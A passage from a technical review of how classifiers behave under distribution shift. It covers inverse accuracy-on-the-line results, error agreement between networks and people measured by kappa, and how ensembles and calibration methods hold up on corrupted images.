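A developer who selects the version with the best ID accuracy keeps the late one and discards two that would do better after the shift. If researchers select from every run in a study this way, the remaining models all have an ID accuracy of about 95%, and the range is too narrow to show a trend. Teney and colleagues cite a benchmark whose makers tuned every method for ID accuracy, got 98% to 99% from all of them, and reported that ID and OOD accuracy were unrelated.

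Teney and colleagues also tried five other data sets, with standard networks, several common training methods and ten seeds each, and plotted the results after every pass through the data. Four of the five showed inverse relations to some extent. The clearest were WildTime-arXiv, which tests text classifiers on scientific papers from later years, and Waterbirds, which tests whether a model can tell water birds from land birds. The Waterbirds images show birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, so it is a constructed test more than a sample of the real world. Teney and colleagues also collected inverse cases from other people's results, including three benchmarks on whether one sentence follows from another. Because they went looking for such cases, the collection shows that inverse lines occur but not how often, which they say is hard to estimate.

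Their explanation relies on spurious features. They prove that adding one to a simple linear model can reduce its error on ID data and increase it on OOD data. Suppose the task is to predict a number *y*, and a reliable feature *x* predicts it with an average squared error of 1 everywhere. A spurious feature *z* equals *y* plus random noise, and on familiar data the noise also has an average square of 1. The best rule on familiar data is then to average *x* and *z*, which cuts the error to 0.5. In general, the error of this rule is

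error = (1 + average square of the noise in *z*) / 4.

If the shift raises the average square of the noise to 9, the error becomes 2.5, while a model that ignores *z* still has an error of 1. If the average square rises only to 2, the error is 0.75, and the model that uses the spurious feature is still ahead. The two models tie when it is 3. The same feature can therefore produce a rising line under a mild shift and a falling one under a severe shift. Teney and colleagues propose a rough ordering in which small shifts give rising lines, larger ones give vertical or falling lines, and extreme ones leave every model performing poorly.

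### Wrong labels and features that don't matter

Errors in the training labels can also produce a falling line, as *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed in two experiments. In one, networks learned to tell whether a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection was below 5. The researchers coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, then flipped some of the training labels and trained each network until it fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The OOD test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher ID accuracy had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were flipped, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

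The other experiment used satellite images in 30 classes, in a version of the data where the region of the world partly predicted the label. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 networks of five designs and corrupted labels with probability 0.5.

| Training labels | Did the network fit every training label? | Relation of ID to OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Rising |
| Noisy | Yes | Falling |
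| Noisy | No (early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller networks) | Rising, but weaker |

Spurious features alone still gave a rising line, and further tests suggested that label noise alone did too.

This happens because the real signal in an image points to the right class, so a network has to use something else to memorise a wrong label. Sanyal and colleagues call input features unrelated to the task *nuisance features*. A network can put small weights on many of them without losing much accuracy on familiar data, but if the shift moves those features, the small effects add up.

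Their theorem covers a linear classifier and a shift that affects only the nuisance features. It concerns inputs that the classifier assigns to one of the two classes, and assumes that the shift pushes their scores towards the other. For such an input, the chance that the shift flips the answer is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Here *k* is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and τ and *M* are its smallest and largest weights on them. The shift moves these features against the weights by an average distance γ, with random variation σ. *C* is the highest score that any input gets before the shift.

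Suppose *C* is 1, every weight is 0.1, γ is 0.5 and σ is 1. Each nuisance feature then lowers the score by 0.05 on average, so 20 of them cancel a score of 1. The formula gives at least a 71% chance of a flipped answer with 40 features, and more than 99.9% with 100. The same shift pushes inputs in the other class further from the boundary, so their answers are less likely to flip. If the two classes are equally common and every input shifts the same way, accuracy should therefore fall towards 50%, not zero.

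In simulations of a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets always raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong. If 1% of labels are wrong, 10,000 examples contain 100 errors and a million contain 10,000. The classifier has to memorise all of them, so it uses more nuisance features as the training set grows. The extra correct examples also help it learn the real signal, which is why its ID accuracy improves.

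Teney and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove a bias in how it was collected. If most photographs of an animal have grass behind it, most of a million more from the same source will too. Teney and colleagues also cite work that found CLIP, a model trained on captioned web pictures, owed its robustness to the makeup of its training data, not the amount.

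The falling line in the satellite experiment required a very high rate of wrong labels and networks that memorised all of them. Sanyal and colleagues had also deliberately added the misleading link between region and label. The result is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it gives little indication of how often the mechanism operates in ordinary, better-labelled data. Developers who stop training before the network fits every label would avoid the worst of the effect. On Camelyon17, too, the damage came with longer training.

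### A falling line inside a rising one

A rising line across a whole OOD test set can contain a large group of images on which the line falls. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a search method called OODSelect to look for such groups. It works as follows:

1. Train many models on the ID data and measure the ID accuracy of each.
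2. Record, for every model and every OOD image, whether the model gets the image right.
3. Choose a number of images, such as 55,000.
4. Find a group of that size on which the models' accuracies have the lowest possible correlation with their ID accuracies.

There are too many possible groups of images to try them all, so OODSelect gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the correlation. A penalty keeps the total weight near the chosen group size. The search uses 60% of the models, the choice of settings uses another 20%, and the reported correlations come from the last 20%.

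Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models to detect whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, using images from four collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 on the full test set, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images that OODSelect found. (The paper's full table, which averages over resampled models, gives 0.85 and −0.46.) On that subset, which makes up 77% of the shifted images, models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate.

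Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose model B has a higher ID accuracy than model A, with the following OOD results:

| Shifted images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 77% of them | 75% | 73% |
| The other 23% | 50% | 70% |
| All | 69% | 72% |

Model B is worse on more than three-quarters of the images, but its large lead on the rest makes it better overall.

For each task, the next table shows the largest group that Salaudeen and colleagues count as inverse, meaning its correlation is about −0.3 or lower. The correlations come from their full table of results. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

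| Task | Shifted examples | Largest inverse group | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, group | Rank correlation, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
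| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The evidence from PACS is the weakest. Its models learned from photographs, paintings and cartoons and had to recognise sketches. The inverse group contains only 250 sketches, and in a group of 750 the correlation is already zero. Even among the 250, the rank correlation is positive, which suggests that a few unusual models produced the negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a group this small may not be informative. They also report that using rank correlation doesn't change their conclusions. That is true for the X-rays, but not for PACS or the group from hospital 5.

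The tissue-slide results contrast oddly with the earlier ones. Correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 correspond to R² values of 0.98 and 0.64, but Baek and colleagues found an R² of only 0.263 on Camelyon17. The rank correlations for the full sets were also lower, at 0.81 and 0.48, which may be because a few very poor models stretched the plot and made the rest look like a line. The studies used different models, and whether Camelyon17 shows a linear relationship at all apparently depends a good deal on that choice.

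### Could a search always find such a group?

OODSelect chooses from 71,433 images, so it could find a group that gives a negative correlation by chance. If models make some of their errors at random, a few weak models will get some images right that a few strong models get wrong, and OODSelect would select those images.

The held-out models are the best answer to this. Luck of that kind wouldn't carry over to models that played no part in the search, so if stronger models were really better on every image, the correlation on the held-out models would be positive. It was strongly negative, at −0.97 for a group of 40,000 X-rays. Because the held-out models could still be close relatives of the others, such as larger or smaller versions of the same design, Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the test with entirely different families of network in the search and in the final test. The inverse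 relation weakened but didn't disappear.

They also compared OODSelect's groups with groups chosen in other ways. Random groups of 55,000 X-rays gave a correlation of 0.84, nearly the same as for the full set. Groups of the images least like the training data, according to CLIP, often gave positive correlations and never matched the negative ones that OODSelect found.

The comparison with the most misclassified images is less clear. Salaudeen and colleagues say that these images give a correlation near zero, and conclude that their method isn't simply picking difficult images. The correlation is 0.00 for groups of up to 1,000 X-rays, possibly because nearly all the models get all of these images wrong, which leaves no differences to correlate. But it is between −0.30 and −0.44 for groups of 2,500 to 10,000, and 0.84 for 55,000.

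Wrong labels in the test set could cause those negative values. In a two-class task, a model that correctly recognises a mislabelled image is marked wrong, so better models will score worse on such images without having learned any spurious feature. Wrong labels can't account for most of a group that contains 77% of the images, but they could help push its correlation below zero, and the controls don't show how much they lower it.

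Salaudeen and colleagues held out models but not images, so every reported correlation uses images that the search itself picked. A hospital that wanted to know whether its next thousand patients would fall into the inverse group would need some way to recognise them, and there is little evidence of one. Of the selected X-rays, 68% had a label for other conditions of the lining of the lungs, against 61% in the full set. Differences in sex, race and the presence of medical devices were smaller. With tens of thousands of images, even slight differences are statistically significant. For the photographs, the researchers asked language and vision models to describe what set the selected images apart. The answers included "frost" and "motion blur", but the researchers call the results inconsistent.

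The controls make it very unlikely that chance produced the large inverse groups. They don't establish that the groups correspond to kinds of patient or photograph that anyone would meet separately, or that spurious features are the only cause. Salaudeen and colleagues worded their main claim differently in two versions of the abstract. In one, the usual positive correlation is "often an artifact" of pooling different kinds of examples. In the other, on the website of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, it "can be an artifact". The weaker wording is safer because the controls leave both of those points open.

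### Do benchmarks with a rising line test the wrong thing?

Researchers built many of these benchmarks to test whether models rely on spurious features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, and then takes any animal on grass for a cow. A companion paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argues that many popular benchmarks can't detect such reliance. Ordinary training often beats the special methods meant to avoid spurious features, and higher accuracy on familiar data generally comes with higher accuracy on shifted data. The paper attributes both results to the benchmarks' shifted data, which lack the harmful changes in spurious features that the benchmarks are supposed to test.

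In the earlier example with *x* and *z*, a benchmark whose shift raises the noise to 2 would rank the model that uses the spurious feature above the one that ignores it. A user might conclude that the first model is robust, although a larger shift would make it fail. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a test is reliable only if the shift reverses the misleading link or makes it much weaker. It also shows that benchmarks with such a reversal don't have a strong rising line.

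One reply is that these benchmarks sample real differences between hospitals or cameras, and that it is reasonable for a model to use any feature that keeps predicting the right answer in new places. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Wenzel's group, who they say hold that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds across the whole data set. Salaudeen and colleagues respond that an average can hide harm to particular groups. If past bias links certain jobs to men in both the training data and the test data, a model that guesses a person's job from their gender will score well overall but still fail the women who hold those jobs.

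Both sides have a point, because they want different things from a benchmark. A sample of real hospitals is the right test of how accurate a model will be on average in a typical new hospital, and its rising line is useful information. It is a poor test of whether the model relies on the dye. Keeping only benchmarks without a rising line would also be a mistake, because the remaining collection could not be used to estimate how often lines hold. This still leaves open what we can learn from either kind of benchmark about situations that nobody has sampled.

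### What follows for agreement

The studies of inverse lines measured accuracy, not how often two models agree or fail together, so their implications for agreement have to be inferred. In the tissue-slide task, which has only two answers, two networks that are each 95% accurate on familiar slides must agree on at least 90% of them. After the shift, the scatter in the results allows each network any accuracy between about 50% and 95%, so their agreement could also vary widely.

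| OOD accuracies of the two networks | Possible agreement | Possible shared error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 90% to 100% | 0% to 5% |
| 95% and 50% | 45% to 55% | 0% to 5% |
| 50% and 50% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 50% |

If the two networks have very different accuracies, their agreement falls sharply, and a user would notice this without labels. The last row is the dangerous case, because both networks fail but may still agree.

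Whether two models keep agreeing after the data shift depends on whether they learned the same misleading feature. Suppose two X-ray models are each 85% accurate on familiar images and agree on 90% of them, and a shift lowers both accuracies to 65%. They could still agree on most images if they rely on the same misleading feature, but would probably agree on fewer if they rely on different ones.

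| | Familiar images | After the shift, same misleading feature | After the shift, different misleading features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each | 85% | 65% | 65% |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Shared error rate | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The agreement figures after the shift are assumptions, and the other numbers follow from them. If both models use the same misleading feature, shared errors triple while agreement stays the same, so ALine would predict unchanged accuracy. Lee and colleagues' simple models showed a similar pattern on tissue slides, where disagreement followed a line but prediction error did not. If the models rely on different features, agreement drops sharply, which is a warning that accuracy may have changed.

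OODSelect provides some indirect evidence on which case is more common. Models not used in the search also did badly on the images it picked, which would be very unlikely if each model had different weaknesses. The inverse relation was weaker between different families of network, so the families probably share only some of their misleading features. Models with different training data may share fewer. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models that they hadn't trained on any of these collections. These models' accuracy on the selected groups rose with ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution that this doesn't show robustness, since all the images may be unfamiliar to such models, or all familiar if the models saw them during their original training.

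Selecting models by ID accuracy is therefore risky for a pair as well as for a single model. A hospital might choose the two models with the best ID scores so that one can check the other. If models with higher ID accuracy tend to do worse on its patients, those two would tend to be among the worst. If their shared training data also taught them the same misleading feature, they would agree on many of their mistakes.

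## People and image classifiers on distorted pictures

The shared error rates in the fog and X-ray examples were calculated from accuracy and agreement. For another group of shifts, researchers have directly measured which pictures two classifiers both get wrong. They altered photographs in ways that ordinary training sets don't cover, tested networks and people on the same pictures, and compared their answers picture by picture. People are the usual backup when a second network isn't good enough, so it matters whether they get the same pictures wrong as the networks do.

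### Line drawings, silhouettes and borrowed textures

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues adapted kappa to compare classifiers and tested it on ten people and sixteen convolutional networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They used 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes, and 1,280 *conflict images*, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The networks' more detailed ImageNet classes, such as dog breeds, counted towards the matching category. For conflict images, the correct answer was the category of the shape.

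| Pictures | Average accuracy of ten people | Average accuracy of sixteen networks |
|---|---|---|
| Line drawings | 87% | 23% |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 45% |
| Conflict images | 78% | 18% |

These averages come from the individual accuracies the researchers list. Their text gives 54% for the networks on silhouettes, which doesn't match the list.

The networks mostly failed on the same pictures. In all three experiments, kappa was higher between networks than between people. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently, had the highest kappa, 0.793 on line drawings. They classified 24% and 20% of the drawings correctly. At that kappa, both were wrong on about 119 of the 160 drawings, compared with 97 if their errors had been independent. With so few drawings, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.68 to 0.91 for the true kappa. This kappa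 was also the highest among 120 pairs, so it is probably somewhat too high by chance.

On conflict images, the errors of CORnet-S were much more like those of ResNet-50, a standard network, than like those of people. The designers of CORnet-S gave it feedback connections so that it would work more like the primate visual system, and they called it the best current model of that system. Its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711, but its average kappa with people was 0.066, compared with 0.068 for ResNet-50 and 0.080 for AlexNet, from 2012. The average between people was 0.331. The highest kappa between CORnet-S and any person was lower than the lowest between any two people.

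Ordinary photographs show very little of how differently people and networks fail, because observers who rarely make errors look nearly identical even if their errors are completely different. Geirhos and colleagues included some ordinary photographs as a baseline, with data from only two people, and both people and networks were right about 96% of the time. On 160 such photographs, two observers would make about six errors each. If they shared none of these errors, kappa would be −0.04. If they shared one, it would be 0.13, and if they shared two, 0.31. A single photograph can therefore change the result from apparent independence to the similarity found between people on conflict images.

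### What makes networks fail together

In a much larger follow-up experiment, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) recorded 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 shifted data sets and tested 52 models on the same pictures. Twelve data sets applied a distortion such as blur, noise, low contrast or rotation, most of them at several strengths. The other five were sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, conflict images, and *stylised* pictures, which replace a photograph's texture with the style of a painting.

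On sketches, nearly all the models formed one group with very similar errors. The group included convolutional networks, transformers, networks trained without labels, and networks hardened against adversarial pictures. The researchers proposed that models trained on similar pictures learn the same spurious features, which they call shortcuts. They tested this by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with four other networks. The table shows the kappa of each pair.

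| Pictures | VGG-16, same training pictures | Small transformer, same training pictures | BagNet-9, same training pictures | ResNet-50, stylised training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Stylised pictures | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Line drawings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Conflict images | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

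BagNet-9 is deliberately limited to using small patches of a picture, so it can't learn all the shortcuts that the other networks can. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 have different designs but learned from the same pictures. Their errors were more alike than those of ResNet-50 and a second ResNet-50 that had learned from stylised pictures. This held on all five data sets, though only just on silhouettes. It is fairly good evidence that different training data do more than a different design to keep two networks from making similar errors.

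Part of the difference may come from unequal accuracy, which limits how high kappa can be. ResNet-50 was right on only 14% of the line drawings in the 2020 experiment. If the stylised version was right on half of them, the kappa between the two models couldn't exceed 0.28, however much their errors overlapped.

In the last column, the two ResNet-50s have a kappa of 0.09 on stylised pictures and 0.67 on silhouettes. An engineer who tested them only on stylised pictures would reasonably conclude that their errors were close to independent, but that conclusion would be badly wrong for silhouettes.

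Kappa was steadier for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, at 0.56 to 0.74. That is close to the average of roughly 0.6 that Mania and colleagues found among ImageNet classifiers on ordinary photographs, although their task had a thousand classes instead of 16. Even when kappa is steady, two networks can make far more errors on the same images if their accuracy falls. On ordinary photographs, two networks that are 96% accurate can both be wrong on at most 4%. On line drawings, with the accuracies from 2020 and a kappa of 0.68, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 would both be wrong on about 77%.

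### Would a person catch the errors?

The kappa of 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people is weaker evidence than it seems for the conclusion by Geirhos and colleagues that networks and people very likely use different strategies. It is close to 0, the value expected if their errors were independent, but if a network is right on 18% of pictures and a person on 78%, kappa can't exceed about 0.12, even if the network fails on every picture that the person gets wrong. The measured value is around half that maximum. Comparing it with the 0.331 between people is also unfair, since people have similar accuracies and can reach much higher values.

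If one observer is a backup for another, the more useful number is how often the second is wrong when the first is wrong. The next table gives this rate for conflict images, and the figures are approximate because they are calculated from average accuracies and kappas.

| First observer | Second observer | Kappa | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Second wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
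| ResNet-50 | CORnet-S | 0.711 | 78% | 67% | 95% |
| ResNet-50 | A person | 0.068 | 21% | 18% | 25% |
| One person | Another person | 0.331 | 11% | 5% | 48% |

A person would catch three-quarters of ResNet-50's errors, while CORnet-S would catch one in twenty. Most of that difference comes from people being much better at the task, since CORnet-S would still miss 82% of the errors if it failed independently of ResNet-50. People's errors are not fully independent either, since a second person would miss almost half of the first person's errors.

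People's advantage should therefore shrink as networks become more accurate, and by 2021 some networks were already ahead. Geirhos and colleagues found that the best transformer was more accurate than people on average across the 17 data sets, though people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second and might do better with more time. The largest gains in accuracy came from bigger training sets, which had a much less regular effect on how closely networks resembled people.

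| Model | Training pictures | Average accuracy on the shifted data | Average kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 | 940 million | 68% | 0.211 |
| Large transformer | 1 million | 71% | 0.222 |
| Large transformer | 14 million | 73% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |

Noisy Student, which learned largely from labels that another network had assigned, was the most accurate model but had one of the lowest kappas with people. CLIP had the highest. In a regression over all 52 models, large training sets raised kappa with people, but the table shows that more pictures alone don't guarantee a high kappa. To find out what made CLIP different, Geirhos and colleagues relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a ResNet-50 on it, which didn't help. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50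 did poorly on most of the shifted data.

The averages also combine two different patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, conflict images and blurred pictures, people were more robust than the networks. On these data sets, the more accurate a model was, the more its errors resembled people's, and the researchers call accuracy a near-perfect predictor of kappa. On the other twelve data sets, models did better than people, and the errors of more accurate models were no more like people's. Both patterns are roughly what the limit on kappa would produce by itself, because the highest kappa a model can reach rises as its accuracy approaches people's and falls as its accuracy moves past theirs. The data don't show how much of the pattern is due to this limit and how much to a real change in which pictures are hard for the models.

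### Which differences are real

The 2020 study gave 95% intervals for each network's average kappa with people, but the 2021 study's ranking lists only a single number for each model. Klein and colleagues calculated intervals from the 2021 data by *bootstrapping*. A computer randomly draws as many pictures from a test as the test contains, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa on them. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Klein and colleagues repeated the whole calculation for each draw, including the averages over people, distortion strengths and data sets.

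People's errors still resembled each other's more than any model's errors resembled people's. But each model's interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it, so the difference between 0.208 and 0.211 in the table above is meaningless, and even CLIP's lead over the next model, which had 0.252, is uncertain. Rankings from different draws had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the original ranking, which means about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. (The paper reports 88%, but the correlation it uses is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch.) The ranking can therefore separate good models from bad ones, but not models ranked close together.

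Klein and colleagues found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and uses the 2021 data for part of its score. CLIP came first again, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. These intervals are rougher because Klein and colleagues had to simulate the models' individual answers, which the benchmark doesn't keep.

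They advise that future experiments use at least 1,000 pictures per classifier and aim for accuracies near 75%, and no higher than 90%. Many of the 2021 tests had as few as 160 pictures at each strength of distortion.

Bootstrapping deals with noise but not with the limit that unequal accuracies place on kappa. Klein and colleagues point out that pairs of people would be expected to have higher kappas than person-model pairs simply because people's accuracies are closer together. Leaving out the badly matched tests would not solve this, because the omitted tests would differ from model to model and the scores would no longer be comparable. The gap between people and networks is probably real, but its size, which Klein and colleagues put at about 0.2, is therefore hard to interpret.

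### From slight distortion to unrecognisable pictures

The comparisons so far have mostly averaged over strengths of distortion, which can hide a lot because kappa depends on how hard the pictures are. The settings of different distortions also have no common unit, so an amount of blur can't be matched directly to an amount of noise. To compare distortions, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, took 14 kinds from the 2021 data and ranked the 65 distorted conditions, each a kind of distortion at one strength, by how much they reduced human accuracy.

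To do this, they converted each accuracy *a* to a *logit*, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the ends of the scale much as the probit does. Then

difficulty score = (mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation of the undistorted logits.

On undistorted pictures, the mean logit was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that lowers people's accuracy to 75% therefore scores about −3.7, and one that lowers it to 50% scores about −7.6. A clustering method sorted the scores into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. In the extreme group, people did no better than guessing.

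Kappa between people was similar for most near-OOD distortions. For some, such as low contrast, it was slightly higher than on undistorted pictures, although people made more errors. It fell in the far-OOD group and was close to zero in the extreme group. How fast it fell depended on the distortion, though the paper contradicts itself on pixel noise, reporting a sharp fall in one passage and hardly any change in another.

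Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function explains this rise and fall. At a given error rate, kappa is higher when difficulty varies more from picture to picture. A moderate distortion makes some pictures unrecognisable to nearly everyone and leaves others clear, so difficulty varies a lot. At the most extreme distortion, every picture is equally hard and the variance is zero. Two people guessing at random among 16 categories are both wrong on 88% of the pictures, even though their errors are independent.

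Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, after correcting for chance. This corresponds to *r*, the unknown fraction in the fog example. Between people, it was highest under near-OOD distortions and fell faster than kappa as distortion increased. The researchers suggest that a slightly distorted picture often resembles one specific other object, which misleads several people in the same way, while a badly distorted one resembles nothing in particular. If so, on badly distorted pictures, people who check each other's work would notice more of the cases where both are wrong, because their answers would differ. The two measures also diverged at very low contrast, where people largely agreed on which pictures were recognisable but gave different wrong answers on the rest.

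Xu and colleagues then compared 31 models with people. They divided each model's similarity to people by the similarity between people, and averaged the results for kappa and for matching wrong answers. The abstract and the introduction of the paper contradict each other on how convolutional networks compare with transformers. The results agree with the abstract:

| Models | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
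| Vision-language models, such as CLIP | Among the closest to people | Among the closest to people |
| Convolutional networks | Among the closest to people | Least like people |
| Vision transformers | Least like people | Among the closest to people |

Under far-OOD blur and pixel noise, the convolutional networks' kappa with people was close to zero. No model in either group was nearly as similar to people as people were to each other.

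Someone looking for networks that fail like people on severe distortions would therefore have picked the wrong family by testing on mild ones. It is less clear that the networks' design is responsible. Xu and colleagues' group of transformers includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network with a larger training set than most of the others. The vision-language models also learned from different data. Xu and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of design and training.

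Unequal accuracy could also produce much of the reversal, because it limits how high kappa can go, and dividing by the similarity between people doesn't remove that limit. If people are right on 85% of mildly distorted pictures and a strong transformer on 97%, the kappa between them can't exceed 0.30. If severe distortion reduces people's accuracy to 50% and a convolutional network's to 15%, the limit is again 0.30, this time because the network is too inaccurate. Both cases are plausible, since transformers often matched or beat the other networks' accuracy and the convolutional networks broke down under some severe distortions.

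Differences between distortions remain even when their difficulty is similar. Xu and colleagues compared the patterns of people's mistakes, such as which categories they confused. Difficulty explained more of the variation than the kind of distortion did, but the kind still had a small effect. Klein and colleagues compared rankings of models by their kappa with people on each of the 17 data sets from 2021, and found very similar rankings for some pairs of data sets but not for others.

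A person's value as a check on a network depends on both of their error rates at the difficulty they actually face. If the person is right on 90% of mildly distorted pictures and errs independently of the network, the person catches 90% of the network's errors. If both are at chance on severely distorted pictures, their errors are still independent, but the person catches only 6%.

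## Ensembles of networks on corrupted images

An engineer can also combine several networks into an *ensemble*, which averages the probabilities they assign to each class. An ensemble improves on its members only when they make different errors, so a shift that caused them all to make the same errors would remove the improvement. Corrupted images are a good test of this because researchers can add blur or noise in steps and measure how much the members differ at each step.

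### What the members' differences are worth

The *Brier score* measures how far a network's probabilities are from the right answer. For each class, take the difference between the network's probability and the true value (1 for the right class, 0 for the others), square it, and add up the squares. A perfect answer scores 0 and a completely confident wrong one scores 2. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, split an ensemble's score into two parts:

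ensemble Brier score = average Brier score of the members − diversity.

Here *diversity* is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes. Suppose a picture shows a cat. Network A gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", and network B gives 30% and 70%. A scores 0.02 and B scores 0.98, an average of 0.50. The ensemble gives 60% to "cat" and scores 0.32. The diversity is the difference, 0.18.

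Diversity is never negative, so by this measure an ensemble always does at least as well as its average member. It can still do worse than its best member, as it does here. More diversity doesn't always make an ensemble better. Two networks that both gave 60% to "cat" would have no diversity, but their ensemble would also score 0.32. Making the members more diverse helps only if diversity rises by more than their average error.

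The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. If two of three very confident members give the same wrong answer, the ensemble is wrong, even though a member picked at random would be right a third of the time.

### Why networks from different random starts differ

The members of a typical ensemble have the same design and training pictures, and differ only in their random starting values and the order of the pictures during training. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) investigates why the trained networks still differ as much as they do.

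Many quite different settings of a network's weights give low error on the training images, and the starting weights largely determine which one training reaches. Fort and colleagues trained three convolutional network designs on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Snapshots from one training run made similar predictions, while networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more. Moving a trained network's weights in random directions or switching off random parts changed its predictions little, even when the weights had moved far.

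If two networks erred independently and picked their wrong answers at random, their disagreement would be

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1),

where *a* and *b* are their accuracies and *C* is the number of classes. For two 90% networks and ten classes, that is 18.9% of pictures. Networks from different starts came closer to this limit than the variants did, but didn't reach it, as one would expect from the high kappas between networks in the previous section.

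Fort and colleagues also gave CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when all the predictions match, to measure how much the networks' probabilities differed. It was 0.384 for networks trained from different starts, 0.153 for snapshots of one training run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for variants of one network. Every answer to these pictures is wrong, so an ensemble does best to give low confidence, and members that differ more make the average less confident.

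The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still uses this account to explain why ensembles work. But fine-tuned copies of one foundation model share most of their starting values, and in Saxena and colleagues' tests such copies often agreed too much after a shift. Combining them would probably help less than combining networks trained from scratch.

### Accuracy and calibration as corruption grows

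Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether ensembles keep their advantage as image quality falls. They applied 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths each to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, making 80 corrupted versions of each test set. They compared an ensemble of ten networks with a single network and with several other methods meant to give more realistic probabilities.

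One of these methods, *temperature scaling*, adjusts a trained network's confidence by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out ID images. Another, *dropout*, runs one network many times with different random parts switched off and averages the predictions.

All the methods became less accurate as the corruption grew, and the ensembles remained the most accurate. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between a method's confidence and its accuracy. A quarter of the 80 corrupted versions have an error below the lower quartile, and a quarter have an error above the upper quartile.

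| Calibration error | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
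| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |

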